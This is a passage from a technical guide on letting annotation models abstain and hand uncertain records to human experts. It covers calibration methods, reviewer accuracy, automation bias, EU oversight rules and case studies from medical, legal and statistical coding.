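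The model, prompt, codebook and confidence score all have to be final before calibration begins. If a team compares five scores on its labelled files and keeps the best one, it needs new labelled files to set the threshold, or it has to divide $\delta$ among the five scores.

Mistakes in the experts' labels count against the model and can reduce coverage. If the expert mislabels 4% of records, even a perfect model would appear to make about 12 errors among 300 accepted calibration records, but fixed-sequence testing allows at most 9 at a 5% limit. When experts often disagree on a variable, a guarantee covers only agreement with whoever labelled the calibration set. Jung and colleagues accurately describe theirs as a guarantee of human agreement.

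The confidence level applies to each variable separately. A project that calibrates 50 variables at 90% confidence should expect up to five to exceed their error limits, without knowing which. To be 90% sure that all 50 are within a 5% limit, each variable would need 122 accepted records with no errors.

The test limits the average error rate across all accepted records, but the rate among records near the threshold can be much higher. In the example with 300 accepted records and 9 errors, the 50 least confident labels might contain 6 of the errors, a rate of 12%, even though the threshold passed a 5% test. If misses matter most, the team can apply the same test to the accepted "No" labels alone and set a separate, stricter threshold for them.

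### Which procedure to use

Fixed-sequence testing is the safest choice for labels that a caseworker may act on, although it leaves more files for people to label. Conformal labelling suits an organisation that labels many batches and can accept a bad batch if good ones offset it. PAC labelling is usually best for a team that is preparing a single dataset for analysis and has experts to label the records the model declines. The error counts in the table come from the example with 500 calibration records, a 5% limit and, where it applies, 90% confidence.

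| | Fixed-sequence testing | Conformal labelling | PAC labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Selective risk | Expected error rate among accepted labels | Completed-dataset error |
| How firm the limit is | Holds with a chosen probability | Holds on average, and a single run may exceed it | Holds with a chosen probability |
| Errors allowed if 300 calibration records are accepted | 9 | 14 | 18 |
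| Files it covers | New files from the same source | A batch of files from the same source | The collection that supplied the sample |
| Experts must label declined files | No | No | Yes, and correctly |
| Main danger | Starting too strictly and approving nothing | Reading the average as a promise about one batch | Trusting single machine labels |
| Best use | Labels that someone may act on | Many batches whose errors average out | One finished dataset for analysis |

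## Handing declined cases to human experts

PAC labelling's error guarantee holds only if experts label the declined records correctly. They won't always do so, because the records declined under a good confidence score are the ones that are hard for anyone. The way a system hands over a record also changes how people read it. A project can try a stronger model first, but a person must still label whatever that model declines.

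### Reviewer accuracy on the declined pile

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a model to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of the roughly 1% it deferred, or passed to a person. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of images in general. But 198 people recruited online, given no information about the model, were right on 58.4% of the deferred images they saw, compared with 50% for guessing.

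That comparison exaggerates the drop somewhat, because the recruits were newcomers and the researchers had picked 80 deferred images so that the model was wrong on exactly half. But reweighting the results to match the model's real accuracy on deferred images raises the recruits' accuracy by only about one percentage point. The recruits were right on 66.3% of the images the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified, so many of the same images were hard for both.

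An abstractor who is 96% accurate in training may do much worse on files the model declined. To find out, a team can draw 150 declined files at random, have abstractors label them as usual, and then have a panel with the full records settle each one. If the abstractors mislabel 12%, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 88% accuracy from 96% but not from 90%. Where the panel finds both labels correct, neither should count as a mistake.

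### How much a fallible reviewer adds

Moon, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, calculated how reviewer error affects the benefit of abstaining. Besides a chatbot that interviews children, their system includes a small language model that labels finished counselling sessions for neglect and for emotional, physical and sexual abuse. They fine-tuned the model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Korean counselling records, and it got all four labels right in 90.7% of 321 test sessions.

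The system refers a session to a counsellor when the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is above a threshold. No counsellors took part in this test. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get all four labels right on 100%, 90% or 80% of the referred sessions. The last column below can be calculated from their other figures.

| Entropy threshold | Sessions referred | All labels right, 100% reviewers | 90% reviewers | 80% reviewers | Model's own accuracy on referred sessions |
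|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6925 | 0% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% | – |
| 0.4575 | 5.61% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.0% | 56% |
| 0.0980 | 24.92% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 78% |
| 0.0660 | 31.15% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 92.2% | 79% |
| 0.0340 | 43.61% | 99.1% | 94.7% | 90.3% | 81% |
| 0.0205 | 53.58% | 100% | 94.6% | 89.3% | 83% |

With perfect reviewers, a stricter threshold always helps. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, referring 53.58% of sessions gives a worse result than referring none. The model had labelled 142 of those 172 sessions correctly, or 83%, so an 80% reviewer replaces more right answers than wrong ones. If $\rho$ is the share of cases referred, $h$ the reviewers' accuracy on them and $m$ the model's, the change in overall accuracy is

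$$\Delta = \rho\,(h - m)$$

By this formula, the published figures at 24.92% and 31.15% are too high for fallible reviewers. At 24.92%, the results should be 93.8% and 91.3%, not 95.0% and 92.5%. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would then add little after the first 5.61% of sessions, where the model was right barely more than half the time.

Assuming that reviewers get 80% of sessions right isn't pessimistic, because a session counts as right only if all four labels are. Someone who gets each label right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right in 81% of sessions. Moon and colleagues assumed the same accuracy at every threshold, although reviewers would probably do worst on the small set of hard cases at the top of the table.

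The assumed accuracy of the reviewers can even affect the choice of model. The researchers preferred Qwen to Polyglot-Ko-5.8B, which gave full confidence to so many of its labels that no threshold could refer more than 20.56% of sessions to reviewers. At that limit, with reviewers who are right 80% of the time, Polyglot reached 93.1% accuracy, slightly above anything they report for Qwen. The gap is about one session in 321, so it doesn't show that Polyglot is better, but Qwen's advantage depends on having very good reviewers.

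The 100% in the last row is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on 149 accepted sessions without an error. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, the binomial upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5% at 90% confidence, and the researchers chose this threshold using the test sessions themselves. They also did not model the burden of referrals. They cite a caseload of 76 a month for a South Korean counsellor. At that threshold, the counsellor would still have to review about 41 of them.

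### What people do when the model defers

Many evaluations of selective prediction assume that a person who receives a deferred case behaves as if there were no AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this by showing each participant 20 deferred images under each of four conditions: no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. The notice alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image.

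A later experiment was less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients, described in written cases, who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, so the model made three predictions. One group saw all of them. The other saw some predictions, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the ones the system withheld. These are the results for the conditions where the model was wrong or the system withheld its prediction:

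| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as if they had seen the errors. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, so the selection rule did not cause the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it implied nothing about the diagnosis. Or they may have focused on the predictions still on the screen. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by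 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

The same situation arises in annotation when a model fills in 40 variables on a file and leaves 10 blank. A reviewer may lean towards "No" on the blanks, which risks the worse error where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A project should measure its reviewers' misses and false alarms with the screen and message they will use in the real work.

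Telling experts when to ignore the model can work well, though. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a breast-screening display with three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, and an uncertain zone with an instruction for radiologists to rely on their own reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, was at least 93% with the display, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The lead radiologist said larger reader studies were still needed.

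### When the model's label is on the screen

Experience reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

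Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. After adjustment, that group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower than the other group's. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

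Errors that break a codebook rule are especially hard to catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the annotation rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. When participants had to type in the right value, they made fewer corrections, but accuracy barely changed (68% against 66%) because they also changed fewer figures that were already right.

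A language model's suggestions don't always save annotators time, and they can change which labels annotators choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with a model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions took longer, partly because they also had to rate them. The majority of five annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and with 81–87% when they saw them. In the same 200 quotes, the theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times without suggestions and 19 times with them.

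GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. If reviewers see the model's answer while labelling declined files, their labels are therefore useless for testing the model or setting its threshold.

It is less clear that showing the label makes the reviewer less accurate. In the Serengeti experiment, seeing the model's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the prediction helps if the model is right on more than 63% of the declined cases. It was right on only 57.7% of the deferred images, so hiding the prediction was slightly better. For most of the child-abuse referrals in the table, the model was right more than 75% of the time, so a counsellor might gain from seeing its label. Nobody has tested that, and counsellors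 may not respond to predictions as the participants in the Serengeti experiment did.

### Designing the review screen

A reviewer can label the file first and see the model's answer afterwards. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) worked this way, and an expert then settled the disagreements. The model sometimes found labels people had overlooked, and the project kept an independent human label for every record. Suppose a reviewer is right on 88% of declined files, the model is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. The two would then disagree on 31% of files, and the reviewer would be right in 71% of those cases. A reviewer should therefore change a label only after finding evidence they had missed.

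The model's reason for declining is worth showing when the reviewer can act on it. If the reason is "The toxicology report is missing", the reviewer can look for the report. But "The model leans towards 'Yes' but the sister's statement is vague" reveals which label the model favours. Beck and colleagues cite work in which misleading explanations made people less accurate even when the AI's suggestion was right. If the only reason is a low score, a plain notice that the file needs a careful reading is probably enough. For a file with many variables, Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest asking the reviewer the declined questions before showing the accepted labels, though they didn't test this.

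A shortlist of likely labels is no help on a yes/no variable, because it would contain both labels. With dozens of diagnostic codes, a list of the five most likely saves the reviewer searching, and Schroeder and colleagues think that showing alternatives might make reviewers less inclined to accept a single suggestion. However, the right code may be missing from the list, and the reviewer may settle for the nearest one. A team can use its calibration set to check how often the right code would be missing, and should keep the full codebook one click away.

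**One reviewer or two.** If two reviewers label a yes/no variable separately and a third breaks ties, reviewers who are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% accuracy together if their errors are independent. This takes an average of 2.32 readings per file. Their errors won't be independent if both have seen the model's suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, showing annotators GPT-4's labels raised the share that all five endorsed from 8% to as much as 38%.

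### A week in the queue

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a week and must label each one yes or no. The model labels 600 with a selective risk of 3% and declines 400. Three reviewers each read 30 files a day at 12 minutes a file, or 450 readings a week in total. They are right on 96% of ordinary files and 88% of declined ones.

If the agency plans with the 96% figure, it expects 18 errors from the model and 16 from the reviewers, or 3.4% of the week's files. It actually gets 18 from the model and 48 from the reviewers, or 6.6%. Reading times measured on ordinary files similarly underestimate the time reviewers need for declined ones. Bondi and colleagues allowed one second for an easy image and 5–10 seconds for a difficult one.

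After reading every declined file once, the agency has 50 readings left for the week. It uses them on the 40 files where an error would do the most harm, giving each a second reader. The two readers disagree on about eight files, which go to a third. If the readers' errors are independent, accuracy on those 40 files rises from 88% to 96%, and the expected number of errors falls from about five to fewer than two. This brings the week's total to 448 readings out of a possible 450.

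If one reviewer is ill on Thursday and Friday and the team finishes 58 readings short, the order of the queue determines which files wait. Reports that may need urgent action should come first, followed by the files where a reading prevents the most expected harm, so that the files left over are those where waiting matters least. The team should shuffle the files within each day's batch, because a reviewer who knows that the files most likely to be "Yes" come first can guess the model's label from a file's position.

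The agency has several ways to deal with the 58 leftover files, and none is free:

- It can accept the model's labels. If the model is right on 85% of these files, about nine wrong labels join the accepted set, and selective risk rises from 3% to 4.1%. Any guarantee for the original threshold no longer applies. The completed dataset hardly suffers, because reviewers would have mislabelled about seven of the same files.
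- It can leave them marked "awaiting review". But a normal week has only two spare readings, so the backlog would take 29 weeks to clear.
- It can suspend second readings for a week. That frees 48 readings and clears most of the backlog, at a cost of about three more errors on the files where errors matter most.

Accepting the labels is reasonable for a purely statistical dataset, as long as the agency records the change of threshold. If a caseworker may act on the label, the urgent files should be done first and the rest should wait. Asking reviewers to read faster is a poor solution if they can see the model's answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more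 frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The better remedy is to leave slack in the schedule beforehand. If the agency had planned for 380 readings a week instead of 448, the two days of illness would not have caused a backlog. Reviewers could spend some of the spare time on ordinary files. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who hand routine work to AI may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. Random audits already give reviewers some ordinary files.

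### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold depends only on how likely the model is to be wrong. Suppose one file contains a vague note about a man's mood, and the model has a 60% chance of labeling it correctly while an expert has a 55% chance. A second file is full of local police abbreviations, and the model has an 80% chance while the expert has a 97% chance. A threshold sends the first file to the expert before the second, although the expert is more likely than the model to be right only on the second.

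Learning to defer trains the hand-over rule on the expert's errors as well as the model's. Bondi and colleagues trace the idea to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In Mozannar and Sontag's version, "Defer" becomes an extra label. For a record $x$ with correct label $y$ and expert label $m$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

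The probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Defer" add up to 1. The first term rewards probability on the correct label, and the second rewards probability on "Defer" only for records that the expert got right. The loss is lowest when the three probabilities are in proportion to the chance that the answer is "Yes", the chance that it is "No", and the chance that the expert would be right. The system then defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best label. On the first file above, it keeps the model's label, which has a 0.60 chance of being right, compared with 0.55 for the expert. On the second, it defers because the expert has a 0.97 chance of being right, compared with 0.80 for the model's label.

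Training a deferral rule requires two human labels for each record, one from the expert and a more trustworthy one to judge it by. Most annotation projects have a single label that serves as both, so the expert appears never to be wrong and the rule learns to defer everything unless training penalizes deferral. Even with both labels, 500 records contain only about 50 mistakes by an expert who errs on 10% of them. That is few examples for learning a pattern, and the pattern may change when that expert leaves. Old labels also come from people who worked without AI, and Jabbour and colleagues found that a deferral message changes which mistakes people make.

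Bondi and colleagues had enough labels because at least five volunteers had classified every photograph. They used a simpler rule, which defers to a person when the model's score falls between two thresholds. They chose the thresholds that gave people and the model the highest combined accuracy on past labels, with a limit on the share of images deferred. On the images used for tuning, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Choosing perfectly between them for each image would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. They estimated that deferring 1% of images would take at most three hours of human time a month, compared with 302 hours to check every image.

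A project with a few hundred double-labelled files can get part of the benefit without training anything. It can compare reviewer and model accuracy in a few broad groups, such as police reports and medical notes at two levels of confidence, and stop deferring cases in any group where the reviewer is no more accurate than the model.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of failed oversight in which the manager named as responsible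 does not understand the system and cannot change it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in fields such as education, employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that organisations must still support AI literacy among their staff.

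Whether an annotation system counts as high-risk depends on how its labels are used. A database of past deaths used only for statistics probably doesn't qualify, but a system whose labels help decide whether a family gets a benefit may well. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation already applies to such decisions. It restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and rest solely on automated processing. A review queue for doubtful files doesn't satisfy either article by itself, because nobody reviews the files the model labelled with confidence. If an accepted "Yes" can lead straight to a decision, someone with the authority to overrule it must review that file too.

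## What abstention has achieved in expert work

In 2023, researchers at Stanford published a test of selective prediction on hospital records. Their classifiers used counts of words and short phrases, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The study is still useful because it assigned a penalty to errors and measured whether abstaining reduced the total penalty.

### Clinical notes before language models

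The researchers worked on five variables, one of which was depression, with 1,563 notes. The other four had about 600 to 660 reports each and covered whether a patient had glioblastoma (a brain cancer), whether a surgeon had removed a rectal cancer, and whether the operation was one of two standard types. Abstractors had labelled the records by hand. Most of those who labelled glioblastoma had no clinical training, so clinicians labelled a subset as a check.

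To set the prices, clinicians and abstractors said how many charts they would read to prevent one error. The six usable answers averaged 13.5 charts for a false positive and 8 for a miss. Under the two-threshold rule, these prices mean entering "No" below a probability of 0.125 and "Yes" above about 0.93. The researchers instead searched labelled charts for the cheapest pair of thresholds. For the four cancer variables, abstaining changed the results as follows:

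| Variable | Declined | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 43% | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.96 | −51% |
| Rectal cancer removed | 9% | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.93 | −16% |
| Low anterior resection | 10% | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.99 → 1.00 | −41% |
| Abdominoperineal resection | 5% | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.99 → 0.99 | −35% |

For glioblastoma, abstention halved the classifier's loss, but the result was only about a third better than fully manual review, assuming that abstractors make no mistakes. The published rates imply that without abstention, the classifier's errors were equivalent to about 1.3 manual reviews per report. With abstention, the loss fell to about 0.65 reviews per report, compared with 1 if people had read every report. For the removal of rectal cancer, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.8 to 0.9, not much better than reading everything.

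The surgical results may also be too favourable. The 601 charts came from 298 patients, and the researchers split them into training and test sets by chart. A classifier could therefore have been trained on one of a patient's charts and tested on another.

For depression, the researchers varied the prices, and the classifiers declined from 0% to 97% of the notes. The effect on total cost ranged from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. Abstaining can raise the total cost because thresholds that minimize cost on one set of notes may not do so on the next.

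### GPT-4o on drugs that patients might stop

Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, gave GPT-4o the harder task of finding drugs that older patients might be better off without. A panel reduced three lists of criteria that doctors had published for this purpose to 81 criteria, and GPT-4o applied them to 626 medications taken by 92 emergency patients. It first picked out the criteria that concerned each drug, then read the patient's test results, history and recent notes to decide whether any of them applied.

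The F1 score was 0.86 for the first step but only 0.58 for the second, where more than half of GPT-4o's recommendations to stop a drug were wrong. The researchers then let the system defer doubtful cases, using either stated confidence or repeated sampling. In the sampling version, GPT-4o answered five times and a vote weighted by its stated confidence chose the label. The F1 scores covered these ranges as the share of deferred cases varied:

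| Step | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant criteria | 0.860–0.863 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Recommending whether to stop the drug | 0.58–0.69 | 0.62–0.73 |

In the second row, both ranges are 0.11 wide. If the lower end of each range is the score without deferral, the two methods gained equally from deferring cases, and repeated sampling is ahead only because voting had already improved the labels.

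Neither method made the recommendations dependable. Under repeated sampling, GPT-4o's confidence in a recommendation never fell below 54.5%, even when the recommendation was wrong, and most scores were much higher. Missing information and other unclear circumstances accounted for 39.3% of the errors. In one case, GPT-4o recommended stopping an antidepressant that can disturb the heart's rhythm, although the record contained no ECG. A person could have looked for one, but the confidence score was a poor guide to which cases needed that kind of check.

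The reference labels are also uncertain. Two medical students labelled the drugs, and in a trial round on 75 medications their kappa for the second step was only 0.33. The students recommended stopping 1.9% of the drugs and GPT-4o 11.6%. Emergency physicians settled the 126 cases where a student and GPT-4o disagreed, but nobody checked the cases where they agreed. If both overlooked a drug that the patient should have stopped, GPT-4o's "No" counted as correct.

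### A second model that checks the quotation

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, accepted labels based on evidence instead of a confidence score. Three models read the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and labeled whether each trial accepted patients with localized disease, patients whose cancer had spread, both, or neither. The models could also answer "unclear", which counts as abstaining here because the full article always settled the question.

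In one version of the test, the models gave only a label. In another, they also had to copy a supporting passage from the abstract, and a program checked that the passage matched the abstract word for word. A judge model, given only the label and the passage, then decided whether the passage was good enough evidence. Each cell below gives the F1 score, averaged over the four labels, followed by coverage. Gemini is the judge in the last column.

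| Model | Label only | With a quotation | Quotation judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.910 at 86.2% | 0.916 at 84.3% | 0.946 at 78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.933 at 98.3% | 0.945 at 92.8% | 0.951 at 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.828 at 96.0% | 0.777 at 94.5% | 0.917 at 73.5% |

The percentages in the last column are probably shares of all 600 runs (200 abstracts, three runs each), although Windisch and colleagues describe them as shares of the predictions that came with a quotation. All of them match whole counts out of 600, but GPT-5.2's 78.8% doesn't match any whole count out of the 506 runs in which it gave a quotation.

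The judge helped Claude most, although part of that gain only reversed the loss caused by asking for a quotation. Gemini lost about a third of its coverage for almost no improvement. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Gemini's coverage fell to 48.0% and its F1 score fell to 0.932, slightly below its score with no judge. Gemini with a quotation but no judge did as well as GPT-5.2 with a judge, and labelled 14 percentage points more of the abstracts. A team should therefore compare models before adding a judge.

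In most of the remaining errors, the model labelled a trial as metastatic only when it accepted patients with either localized or metastatic disease. A judge that sees only a quotation can't catch this error if the abstract mentions only metastatic patients, because the quotation supports the wrong label. The human annotators had the same problem. They agreed on 191 of the 200 trials, and in seven of the nine disagreements the full article mentioned patients with localized disease whom the abstract had left out. Giving the model the full article would probably help more than a stricter judge.

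### Requiring several models to agree

Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, accepted a label only if enough models gave the same one. They ran eight small open models on 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. One task was to decide whether the trial tested a drug. The researchers tried every combination of models, and these are the medians:

| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted labels |
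|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 models agree | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| 3 of 4 agree | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| 4 of 5 agree | 86.6% | 97.8% |
| 3 of 3 agree | 76.1% | 98.2% |

Requiring all three models to agree, rather than just two, cut the error rate from 7.1% to 1.8% but left about a quarter of the abstracts without a label. Weak models lowered coverage much more than accuracy. When four of five models had to agree, the most accurate combinations covered about 90% of the abstracts and the least accurate about 80%. Weak models would have this effect if they make different mistakes from one another, because they would then block agreement more often than they agree on a wrong label.

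The other task was to extract the number of patients in each trial. Four of five models agreed on 89.9% of the abstracts, and the number they agreed on was right in 99.2% of those cases. Wrong numbers are less likely to match by accident than wrong yes/no labels.

Courvoisier and colleagues report that several of these rules matched or beat the human standard of two reviewers and an adjudicator, whose labels were 96.3% accurate on the drug question. That comparison depends on how the researchers corrected the human labels. A fourth reviewer reread the 88 abstracts where at least four models agreed on a label that differed from the human one, and changed 38 of the human labels. This process favours the models, because the reviewer could see their explanations and nobody reread the abstracts on which people and models agreed. In the worst case, where all 38 changes were mistakes and affected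 accepted labels, accuracy under the four-of-five rule would fall from 97.8% to about 93.5%.

Under the same rule, the models mislabel 1.9% of all abstracts, and people still have to label 13.4%. The completed dataset has a lower error rate than the human standard's 3.7% only if those people mislabel fewer than about 13% of the abstracts they receive, which are the ones the models disagreed on.

### Legal document review

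Comparable evidence from law is hard to find. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for privileged documents, which a party to a lawsuit may withhold because they contain confidential legal advice or a lawyer's preparation for the case. The system passes a document to an attorney when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold or an automatic check fails. The paper recommends starting with a threshold of 0.4 and recalibrating monthly on labels that attorneys have verified.

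The test documents were synthetic, and the researchers didn't measure agreement between the people who labelled them. They also didn't test the system with individual parts removed, so the results don't show how much the escalation rule contributes. Attorneys would see the system's suggested labels during review, which could bias their decisions towards those labels, as happened in the annotation experiments.

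### Injury codes in the United States

Statistical agencies have used abstention in live work for years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* covers a decade of a US survey of workplace injuries. Employers describe each injury in a few sentences, and the agency turns the description into codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event and the source. These are the shares that a computer assigned:

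| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% |

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes the early system, which assigned a code only if the code's predicted probability passed a threshold; staff coded the rest. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains how the agency looked for the best threshold. For each candidate value, the agency combined the computer's codes above the threshold with human codes below it, then compared the result with expert codes for 1,000 cases. This amounts to choosing the threshold that minimizes error in the completed dataset.

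The model did not have to be very accurate to allow high coverage here, because the staff made more mistakes than it did. On the 1,000 cases, the usual process of human coding and review got 68.3% of the occupation codes and 52.4% of the event codes right. The statistical model then in use got 75.0% and 61.3%, and a neural network built to replace it got 78.6% and 69.8%. These figures are for coding every case, so they don't show how much accuracy was added by sending uncertain cases to staff. By 2021, the agency had moved to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, according to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024).

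Three experts in different regions had coded each of the 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes, and the national office settled their disagreements. On average, two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time. Measure cites a worker described as a "firefighter/paramedic". The classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, so some of the errors on both sides are probably defensible readings.

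Coverage has also fallen twice. In 2023, it fell for the injury codes but rose for occupation, which suggests a change in the injury classification. Measure had warned that new codes could force a return to manual work until the agency had enough new examples to train on.

### Causes of death in France

In France, a rule-based program codes about 62% of death certificates. A staff shortage left the remaining certificates for 2018 and 2019 uncoded. *Combining a deep-learning-based approach, rule-based automated expert system and targeted manual coding* (Zambetta, Razakamanana et al., 2023) describes how a neural network coded most of them, while people coded about 3% of all certificates. Those coded by people were a research sample, deaths of special interest, such as those of mothers and infants, and the certificates where the network's confidence was lowest in the categories it coded worst.

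This manual work raised agreement with traditional coding from 81.9% to 84.1% on the certificates that the rules could not handle, and by about one percentage point, to 93.4%, on all certificates. The gain is small because people read so few certificates. Manually coding a certificate selected by confidence score improved accuracy 2.4 times as much as coding a random one. The network was wrong on 18.1% of the certificates that the rules could not handle, so it must have been wrong on roughly 43% of those selected by confidence score.

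The final data still undercounted some rare causes, with an estimated 37% too few deaths from "other external causes" and 8% too few from accidental poisoning. Zambetta and colleagues had set their targets for precision, the share of deaths placed in a category that belong there. Precision can be high even when the network places many of a category's deaths elsewhere.

For deaths in 2023, the rules coded 62%, AI 21% and people 15%, and the remaining 2% had no certificate. Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023*, report how many low-confidence certificates the team selected for manual coding to raise the estimated precision of every category:

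| Precision target | Additional certificates |
|---|---|
| 94% | 9,519 |
| 95% | 4,599 |
| 96% | 7,743 |
| 97% | 12,593 |

Going from 96% to 97% required nearly three times as many certificates as going from 94% to 95%. Staff also ran out of time on a separate list of 10,296 certificates, which the team had selected to improve the codes for contributing causes, and left the last 2,576 unread.

### Comparing the gains

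| Task | Reference label | Basis for accepting | Coverage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, 659 reports | Abstractors, with clinicians checking a subset | Classifier's probability | 57% | Specificity 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Drugs to stop, 626 medications | Students, with physicians settling disagreements with the model | Five samples from GPT-4o | Varied | F1 0.62 | Up to 0.73 |
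| Trial eligibility, 200 abstracts, GPT-5.2 | Two annotators and the full article | Quotation judged sufficient | 78.8%, from 86.2% | F1 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Drug trials, 1,020 abstracts | Two reviewers and an adjudicator, revised after models disagreed | Three of three models agree | 76.1%, from 99.8% | Accuracy 92.9% | 98.2% |
| US occupation codes, 1,000 test cases | Three experts and the national office | Model's probability | 89% in 2023 | Staff accuracy 68.3% | Computer accuracy 75.0% on all cases |
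| French deaths the rules couldn't code, 2018–2019 | Traditional coding | Confidence score and type of death | About 92% | Agreement 81.9% | 84.1%, including manual codes |

Abstaining helped most on glioblastoma and the drug-trial abstracts, where it cut the error rate among accepted labels by about two thirds and three quarters, respectively. On the deprescribing task, even GPT-4o's best F1 score, 0.73, is too low for it to label drugs without review. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly on trial eligibility, though it also lost little coverage.

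As in the child-abuse counselling study, the value of human review depends on how often the machine would have been wrong on the records it declined. The published figures imply error rates of about 21% for the declined glioblastoma reports and 24% for abstracts on which three models split, well below the 43% for the low-confidence French certificates. If an abstractor labelled 85% of the declined glioblastoma reports correctly, reading them all (43% of the full set) would raise overall accuracy by less than three percentage points. That could still be worthwhile at the Stanford prices, where one false positive costs as much as 13.5 reviews.

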